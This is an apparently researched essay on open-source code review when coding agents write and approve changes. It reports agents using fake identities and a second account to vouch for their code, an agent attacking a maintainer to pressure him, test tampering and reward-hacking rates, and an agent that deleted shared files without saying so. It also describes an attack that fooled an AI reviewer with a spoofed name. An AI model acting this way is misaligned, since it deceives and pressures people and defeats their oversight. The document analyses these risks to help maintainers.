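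AISI also advises caution in drawing conclusions about agents in general from the incident. It saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, and it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own assessment in October and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

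The pull request also came from a stranger, which gave people reason to be suspicious. They might not be suspicious of a change from a maintainer's own agent.

### How often people review agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews on 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those that did, 59% had reviews only from AI tools. By their count, a person reviewed 5,350 of the 33,596 pull requests, or 16%.

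That looks like neglect of agents' work in particular, but the comparison with people's pull requests in the same projects is less dramatic:

| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by agents (9,616) | Written by people (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People reviewed about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of those by other people (the sum of the last two rows). But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's work. The remaining comments include short ones such as "thanks", so not all of them show that somebody had examined the code.

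Thin review was common before agents arrived. Voss, a blogger, cites a study presented in 2024 in which reviewers on five large projects approved 64.7% of pull requests without comment. Developers also pushed more commits after these approvals than after approvals with comments, so the merged code more often differed from what the reviewer had approved.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) also covers 33,596 pull requests by agents and reports that projects merged 71.5% of them. If the two studies used the same collection, as the identical totals suggest, then projects merged at least about a third of these pull requests with no recorded review, since 61% had none.

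Merge rates and decision times vary widely between agents. Projects merged 82.6% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, and the median decision took less than an hour. They merged 43.0% of Copilot's, with a median of 13 hours. The timings are consistent with developers reading Codex's work carefully before opening the pull request, but also with developers approving it with little scrutiny.

The newest figures are more encouraging, but they depend on what counts as review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed agents' pull requests over time in another collection of GitHub projects. In mid-2025, over half of the merged ones had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for people's pull requests. However, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent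 to work. The equivalent for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. They also cite research by Yu and colleagues suggesting that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents.

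### Is the person who instructed the agent an author or a reviewer?

Ines is arguably a reviewer of her agent's work. She didn't choose the lines, so she can read them as she would a stranger's, without an author's habit of seeing what they meant to write instead of what they wrote.

Ines chose the task and decided what would count as finished. If she asked only for the year 2000 to work, she will probably check the year 2000. A colleague who had never seen her instruction might start from the rules of the calendar and try 1900 as well. Ines is therefore well placed to notice when the agent has failed to do what she asked, but not when she asked for the wrong thing. Where a project requires a second opinion, she should count as an author, and someone else should give that opinion.

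When a maintainer delegates a change to Copilot, GitHub doesn't count her approval of the resulting pull request toward the number the project requires.

A maintainer can't approve her own pull requests, including those Claude Code opens through her login. This rule fails when an agent acts through the reviewer's account.

### Approvals that agents submitted

Adam Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. While preparing for a security audit, he directed many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through his own GitHub account. In October 2026 he published an analysis of the company's records.

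From 3 October the company enforced a rule that every change to its main branch needed a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Manji (2026) reports in *Who Approved This?* that all 263 merges over the next two weeks, excluding those by a dependency bot, satisfied the rule. For 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71 cases, the change also showed signs that another agent had helped write it, but GitHub recorded an ordinary review by a second person.

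Manji made some of these decisions personally and left others to the sessions, but didn't record which. Nobody can now establish who decided each of the 71 approvals, so they don't prove that the code went unread.

The other 192 merges relied on approvals from the accounts of two engineers, and Manji asked both how they worked. One rated the statement that they read and understood every changed line 3 out of 5, and the other rated it 4. The first engineer said they usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff lists the lines a change adds and removes). This engineer had agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post.

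One of the engineers approved two pull requests on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged through Manji's account before anyone had fixed the figure.

This evidence comes from one small company with private code, and Manji managed the engineers who answered, which may have made them less critical. But the same weakness applies to Ines. Her agent could use her login to approve a colleague's pull request, and the colleague couldn't tell that the agent had done it.

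The engineers agreed that review had helped when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real financial data or values at the edge of what the code should accept. One of them ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the project's automated checks had passed. Just reading the diff or confirming the automated test results added little. That kind of review could have missed the faulty leap-year fix, since 1900 was in neither the code nor the tests.

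### How long careful reading takes

On 14 October one of the startup's engineers approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review. Together they changed 1,325 lines, so the engineer approved about 130 lines a minute. The engineer may have read some of the code earlier, and agents may have drafted the reviews, so this rate isn't a reliable measure of how fast the engineer read.

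A measured speed for careful reading would be more useful, but the two paces that programmers suggested for the Node.js virtual file system were a guess and one reviewer's account of his own work. Here is how they compare with the startup's approvals for the original 19,000 lines, assuming a seven-hour day:

| Pace | Lines an hour | Hours for 19,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| The startup's eight approvals | 7,950 | 2.4 |
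| 1,000 lines a day | 143 | 133 |
| Two minutes a line | 30 | 633 |

A volunteer who reviews for five hours a week would need about six months to read the change at a rate of 1,000 lines per full working day, and more than two years at two minutes a line. Several people can divide the work, but then none of them reads the whole change.

At 143 lines an hour, Ines can check about 700 lines a week if she has five hours for it. An agent can write that much in an afternoon. If her project's history shows that she merged 5,000 lines of delegated changes in a week, users can reasonably conclude that she did not read them all closely, even if she signed off on them.

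### The load on maintainers

Review of agents' code may also take more work per change. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code by people (summarised in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). This seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that agents' pull requests attract less discussion, even accounting for their size. Both could be true if many agents' changes get no real review and the rest take longer than usual.

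Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 review comments on agents' pull requests by subject. Reviewers often asked about documentation, code style, tests and security as well as whether the code worked. Comments record only what reviewers noticed, so they can't be used to measure what reviewers missed. Older research links wider review coverage and more participation by reviewers to better software, but it studied code that people wrote.

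Projects appear to be protecting their time at the expense of newcomers. Afroz and colleagues followed 294 repositories and found growing pressure from contributions. They estimated that projects merged about 18% fewer of the changes that one-time contributors submitted than they otherwise would have.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries with experience of code review. Few respondents would reject a pull request just because an AI wrote it. They were willing to spend time on one if it was limited in scope, the contributor explained why the project needed it and had tested it beyond the automated checks, and somebody would answer questions and maintain the code later. The researchers call the work that falls to reviewers when these things are missing "reviewability debt". When the contributor was a newcomer, respondents cared more about how that person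 behaved during the review than about the reputation on their profile.

These are survey answers, and people may be less patient with a real queue of pull requests. The answers still suggest what Ines could attach to a delegated change if she wants a busy colleague to read it.

*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery accept that the quality of AI-written code may improve, but point out that a person still has to assess the extra volume. The article also gives figures on who can pay for that work. The Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income. The six authors add that figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because every project governs itself.

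### When the reviewer is an AI

Maintainers short of time can also have a model review the code, as KeePassXC's maintainers do alongside their own review. Since September 2026, projects on GitHub have been able to accept an AI's approval in place of a person's.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count toward a project's required approvals. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. The approval lapses if somebody pushes new commits. GitHub says Copilot usually finishes a review in less than 30 seconds.

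Five days before that announcement, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. The September announcement mentions no exception for Copilot's own work. If there is none, Ines could ask Copilot for a change, and Copilot's approval would count even though hers wouldn't. The project would then satisfy a rule meant to bring in a second person without a second person reviewing the change.

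Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it also gives projects that count Copilot's approvals a good reason to have a person check any change to the instruction files.

An AI reviewer can give too much weight to a contributor's name. In April 2026, researchers at Manifold Security set up an automatic review using Claude and submitted a malicious change under a well-known developer's name, which git doesn't verify. Claude approved the change, according to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*.

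The test shows that a project can instruct a reviewer to trust certain people and forget that anyone can type their names. It doesn't show how lenient Claude would be by default, because the researchers had configured the workflow to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends". Manifold argued that a human reviewer might question an unusual change from a familiar name, whereas a model can make the same mistake every time.

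People give weight to names too, as Fedor Indutny observed about Node.js. The agent in AISI's test relied on a similar tendency when it had a second account vouch for its code, but the maintainer wasn't persuaded. With an AI reviewer, a project could at least remove the author's details first, so that the model sees only the code.

### What a project with one maintainer can do

Ines has no colleague, so she can't satisfy a rule that requires somebody else's approval unless she turns on Copilot's approvals. That might be sensible for corrections to the manual, and she can limit Copilot's approvals to those files. For the parser, it would add an approval to the record, but her users still wouldn't have a second person's judgement.

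She could look for a human reviewer for her few riskiest changes, such as edits to a parser or a release workflow. Maintainers of small libraries could agree to do this for each other. At 143 lines an hour, a 100-line fix would take about 40 minutes to review, which is reasonable to ask occasionally but not forty times a month.

When nobody is available, she can check the agent's work against something it didn't write, which the startup's engineers found useful. For a date library, this could be a published calendar table or dates that users have reported as troublesome. She should choose these cases before reading the agent's code, because the agent's tests might otherwise steer her toward the years it had already considered.

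She can also keep delegated changes small enough to read in the time she has. As with npm's queue, her approval should come from a device the agent can't access, since Manji concluded that a record the agent can write is not independent evidence of a person's decision.

Finally, she can tell users in the project's README that she maintains the library alone, that agents write some of the code, and that she reads every change to the parser but nobody else does. That might be enough for a hobbyist, but a hospital that depends on the library could decide to review the parser itself or pay somebody to do it.

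## How far a maintainer's record predicts their agents' work

A hobbyist who reads Ines's README and keeps using her library is relying on her eight-year record of releases with few mistakes and quick fixes. Developers who accept her sign-off on an agent's patch and developers who refuse generated code disagree most about how far to rely on that record once an agent writes the code. Her record is evidence of her honesty, her judgement, the care she takes over each change and the security of her credentials. Delegation affects each of these differently, but both sides tend to treat reputation as a single quantity.

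### Which parts of a record carry over

Honesty is the part of a maintainer's record that carries over best to work done with agents. If Ines has always admitted her mistakes, she will probably be truthful about how she uses agents, and users can reasonably believe her when she writes that she reads every change to the parser. This doesn't apply to replies that an agent posts under her name. Ines might also pass on a false account in good faith, because she partly depends on what the agent tells her. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked models afterwards about banned shortcuts they had taken, most would not admit doing anything wrong.

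Much of Ines's judgement carries over too. She still decides which bugs to fix, which features to refuse and what the library should do with an ambiguous date. But her record doesn't show how well she words a task for an agent, chooses a model or judges when to distrust an agent's tests. An expert on calendars could still word a task too narrowly, for example by asking an agent only to make the year 2000 work.

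Care may not carry over, since her users have no record yet of how closely she reads an agent's changes.

Security has always been hard to judge from a record, because a maintainer whose account nobody has stolen may be careful or just lucky, as keyv's users found out. An agent session adds another program that can use Ines's logins, often while it reads text that strangers wrote. Eight uneventful years without an agent provide little evidence about that risk.

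Both sides of the Node.js dispute could sound right because Matteo Collina's pasta comparison is about judgement, while Fedor Indutny's petition is mostly about care.

### The xz backdoor

A record can also mislead people about honesty. For years Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression program that comes with most Linux systems, almost alone. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The next year, people apparently unknown to anyone on the project complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to add another maintainer. Collin had little capacity left for an unpaid project and gave Jia Tan more and more of the work. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

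In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor that would have let anyone with a certain key run commands on some Linux servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it at the end of March because logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should have. The two versions had reached test editions of several Linux distributions but not the main stable ones.

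Collin and the distributions had assumed that somebody who sent good patches for two years wanted xz to work well. The patches were good evidence of skill but poor evidence of intent, because a person planning this attack had every reason to do honest work until the attack. Better release records would have helped only a little. Jia Tan put the code that activated the backdoor in the release archive but not in the git repository, so comparing the two could have exposed it. But a maintainer with commit access could have put it in the repository instead.

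Long records are still useful, partly because they take a lot of work to fake. Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project. But an agent can send patches to many projects at once, which makes a respectable history much easier to build.

### Reputation produced in bulk

People were inflating their histories before coding agents were common. In June 2024, OpenSSF warned maintainers about users who raised their status on GitHub through activity on issues and pull requests that were already closed (Gooding, 2024, *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*). This activity fills up a profile without helping any project.

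By 2026 agents could build a contribution record from real code. In February Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the security company Socket, received an email from "Kai Gritun", who claimed to be an autonomous agent with at least six merged pull requests in OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant program. The sender was looking for important projects to contribute to. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), Socket argued that agents able to submit huge numbers of pull requests could create the conditions for later attacks on important software. The warning concerns how somebody might use the record, and the patches themselves may have been good, as most of Jia Tan's were.

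OpenClaw's own maintainers were struggling to judge contributors. Its repository had about 388,000 stars by late August. In a GitHub (2026) video interview, the maintainers discussed a surge of pull requests and how they were rethinking contributor trust. Six merged patches there may have been weaker evidence of a contributor's trustworthiness than Lawson would have assumed a few years earlier.

A maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a pull request from an autonomous OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. Anthropic (2026) calls the incident a real-world warning sign. The agent in AISI's hacking test invented a second account to vouch for its code.

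Some projects have responded with vouching lists. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool for managing these lists. A project keeps a file of accounts that its maintainers have vouched for, and can stop anyone else from opening a pull request. Maintainers can also denounce an account to block it. Projects can use each other's lists, so a contributor known in one project doesn't have to start again in another.

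A vouching list is harder to manipulate than an automatic count because a person decides who gets on it. If nobody recognised it as an agent, an agent could get past Godot's limit for newcomers with four small fixes, but it would have more trouble getting a maintainer to vouch for it.

The list would not have stopped Jia Tan, though, because Collin knew the account and valued its work. A project that relies on another's list also accepts its maintainers' judgement, including their mistakes. A vouch applies to an account, so if Ines is on the list and her agent uses her login, the agent is vouched for too.

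### An invented example of fault rates

How much could delegation change the quality of an honest maintainer's releases? The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts fit together.

Suppose Ines used to release 10 changes a week that she wrote by hand, and 2% of them contained a fault that she had missed. That is 0.2 faults a week, or about one every five weeks. With an agent she releases 40 changes a week. Before she reviews them, 5% are faulty, and she fixes every fault she catches. The number that reaches users each week is then:

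changes × share that are faulty × (1 − share of faults that review catches)

| | Changes a week | Faulty before review | Review catches | Faults released a week | Faults per change released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | Included in the 2% | Included in the 2% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Agent, careful review | 40 | 5% | 60% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Agent, hurried review | 40 | 5% | 20% | 1.6 | 4% |

With careful review, each change is as reliable as before, so Ines could truthfully tell users that her standards haven't slipped. But her users now receive four times as many faults a week. Someone deciding whether to take a particular fix should look at the rate of faults per change. A hospital that installs every release should care more about the weekly total, and to bring that back to 0.2 faults, Ines would have to catch 90% of the agent's faults.

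The number of changes raises the weekly total but does not directly affect the rate per change. Its indirect effect may be larger, because 40 changes take longer to read than 10. If each change has 50 lines and Ines reads 143 lines an hour, as before, her 40 changes would take her 14 hours. If she has only five hours, she can read about 36% of the lines. If careful reading catches 60% of faults and skimming catches none, she will catch about 21% of faults. Her review could therefore become the hurried one in the table without her becoming careless, if she has no more time for it than before.

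The 5% fault rate depends on the agent. If a better model made only 1% of changes faulty, even hurried review would leave 0.32 faults a week, or 0.8% per change, and each change would be more reliable than the ones Ines writes by hand. Supporters of delegation can fairly argue that tools are moving in this direction. The result also depends on how well Ines describes her tasks, and a model that is excellent on average can still be poor with calendars.

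The example overstates how well review works because it treats all faults as equally serious and equally easy to catch. An agent usually runs the tests before it finishes, so the faults that reach Ines are mostly ones that the tests missed, and they may also be the hardest to see. The example also leaves out benefits, such as bugs that she fixes this year because an agent saved her time.

Ines's users can't see any of the middle columns, only releases and, eventually, faults. After ten weeks they could expect about 8 faults with careful review and 16 with hurried review. They would notice that difference if every fault surfaced at once, but in a date library some won't surface until somebody enters an unusual year. For a while, users would therefore judge the agent's releases by the reputation Ines earned from writing the code herself.

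### Changing the model behind the same name

Ines can change the model her agent uses with one setting, and neither her signature nor her package's attestation will show the change. Only the credit line in her commits might show it, if she has left it on.

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of tests that suggests how much the choice of model could matter. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

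Cheating rates vary a lot between models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A maintainer who switches to a cheaper or older model to save money may therefore also change how often their agents cheat.

Some of the scenarios resemble the work that maintainers delegate. In one, the tester asked an agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Something like this could easily happen on an open-source project's servers.

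The 62.8% figure still doesn't measure the share of Gemini 3.8 Flash's patches that are bad. A model can cheat only where there is a shortcut, and plenty of maintenance tasks, such as correcting a spelling mistake, presumably offer none. Cheating and faults also differ, since an agent can make an honest mistake. With 25 scenarios, the smaller gaps between models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over a model that scored 8% might be slight.

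Rates also move with the setting, as tests by other researchers show:

- AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its hacking tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web.
- Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest, which listed the banned behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after receiving anti-cheating instructions.
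- Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see each other's work. When told that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

Vaid's first condition is close to what Ines does in a bad week, when she merges whatever passes the tests. His later results are concerning if she runs several agents on one project. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Agents working on her library can read its history, so a shortcut she once merged could spread in a similar way. Nobody has shown that this happens in real repositories, and a git history full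 of ordinary work differs from an experimenter's record containing one cheat.

Reports from users give a rough picture of everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4%, destructive actions for 17.2% and tampering with tests for only 1.2%. The model rated 3.4% of the reports severe and 40.7% negligible. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions went well, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. They also leave out anything users didn't notice, and a well-hidden change to a test is easier to miss than a deleted folder.

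In the worked example, switching to a model that cheats more often will produce more faulty changes. Ines may also catch a smaller share of them, because a cheat is an attempt to pass a check.

### Sessions that act against their owner

A low cheating rate doesn't protect Ines if outsiders steer her agent by planting text where it will read it. The agent in AISI's test tried this on other coding agents by leaving instructions for them, according to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*. Resistance to planted text is separate from honesty about a task. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's tests, Faisal writes, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had cheated less.

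The checks on who may instruct an agent can fail too. Anthropic's GitHub action runs Claude inside a project's workflows, and its permission check accepted the wrong accounts. Projects using it had assumed that only people they trusted could direct an agent in their repository.

In a third kind of failure, the agent does what its owner asked but relies on a stranger's work. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a commit of 28 February 2026 to an open-source program that trades cryptocurrency by itself. The commit, which credits Claude Opus as co-author, added a package of useful functions for the Solana cryptocurrency network. That package contained no malicious code, but it depended on another that stole passwords and keys. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, calls the malware PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North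 Korea.

Pezo treats the trading program's owner as a victim without saying so outright. Pezo presents the program as a real-world example of someone using the packages, separate from the packages attributed to the attackers, and says the commit exposed the user's wallets. The owner could have had a spotless record and good intentions, and anyone who installed the program because of that record would still have received the malware.

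Reading the commit would probably not have helped, since a reviewer would have seen a new dependency with a plausible name, and that dependency's own code was clean. OSV's *MAL-2026-5495* (2026), a public advisory on the package that the commit added, appeared on 10 June, more than three months later. ReversingLabs had been detecting the second package since October 2025, so a scan of everything the program installed could have raised an alarm. ReversingLabs sells such scans, but the same applies to any scanner that checks indirect dependencies at every level.

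The attackers had also built a reputation for their packages. Whenever npm removed a malicious package, they published a replacement and pointed the harmless one at it. The harmless package kept its history, just as Jia Tan kept an account with good patches. Pezo thinks the main targets may have been agents, because each package came with documentation full of claims about how well it did its job. In January a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had said it chose the same package because it had a function the bot needed. Pezo writes that the group has fooled agents more successfully than people, but the article gives only these two cases of anyone using the packages, so the comparison is uncertain.

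Ines's judgement about which libraries to rely on is one of the better parts of her record. If her agent picks the dependencies, her users no longer benefit from that judgement unless she looks at each one.

### Limits on what a session may do

Ines can keep more of her record relevant if she limits what she delegates and tells users what the limits are. She could limit an agent by task, by file, by credential or by time:

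| Limit | What Ines might decide | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The agent may fix reported bugs and correct the manual, but not add dependencies | Mostly the agent's instructions | The agent ignores them, or somebody steers it |
| File | The agent may not change the parser's tests, the dependency list or the release workflow | GitHub's rules, if the agent has its own account | A permitted file contains the fault |
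| Credential | The agent gets a key for one repository, with no right to merge or publish | GitHub and the package registry | Ines merges a bad change herself |
| Time | The key expires after the task, and wider permissions lapse when the model changes | GitHub for the key, Ines for the rest | A fault surfaces long after she has relaxed the limits |

Limits by task best match what users know about Ines, because users can see that she judges calendar rules well and can leave the manual to the agent. These limits are also the easiest to break. Cheating still occurred in 8.5% of runs under Kouremetis's strictest instructions, and the line between fixing a bug and changing how the library behaves is often unclear. A rule against new dependencies is one of the more useful limits because Ines can check it at a glance. It would have blocked the PromptMink commit if the owner had enforced it.

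Software can enforce some of these rules if they are written as limits on which files an agent can edit. If the agent can't edit the parser's tests, it can't weaken them to make a bad fix pass. GitHub lets a project require approval from named people for changes to particular files, but this restricts an agent only if it has its own identity.

Limits on credentials protect most against theft and steering because they hold even when the agent is trying to get around them. For the same reason, they are the best way to keep the maintainer's record predictive of security. They don't reduce the fault rate, so in the worked example all 1.6 faults would still reach users through merges that Ines approved.

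Time limits matter because the evidence goes out of date. Suppose Ines lets the agent work on the manual first, then on tests, and opens the parser to it only after 50 delegated changes without a fault. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if *n* trials produce no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Fifty clean changes are compatible with a fault rate of up to 6%, three times the rate for changes she writes by hand. To be reasonably confident of 2% or less, she would need 150 clean changes, about four weeks of work at 40 changes a week, plus however long faults take to surface.

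If she then switches to another model, most of that evidence no longer applies, and she ought to start counting again. AI companies release new models every few months, so an agent's record on her library might never cover much more time than that.
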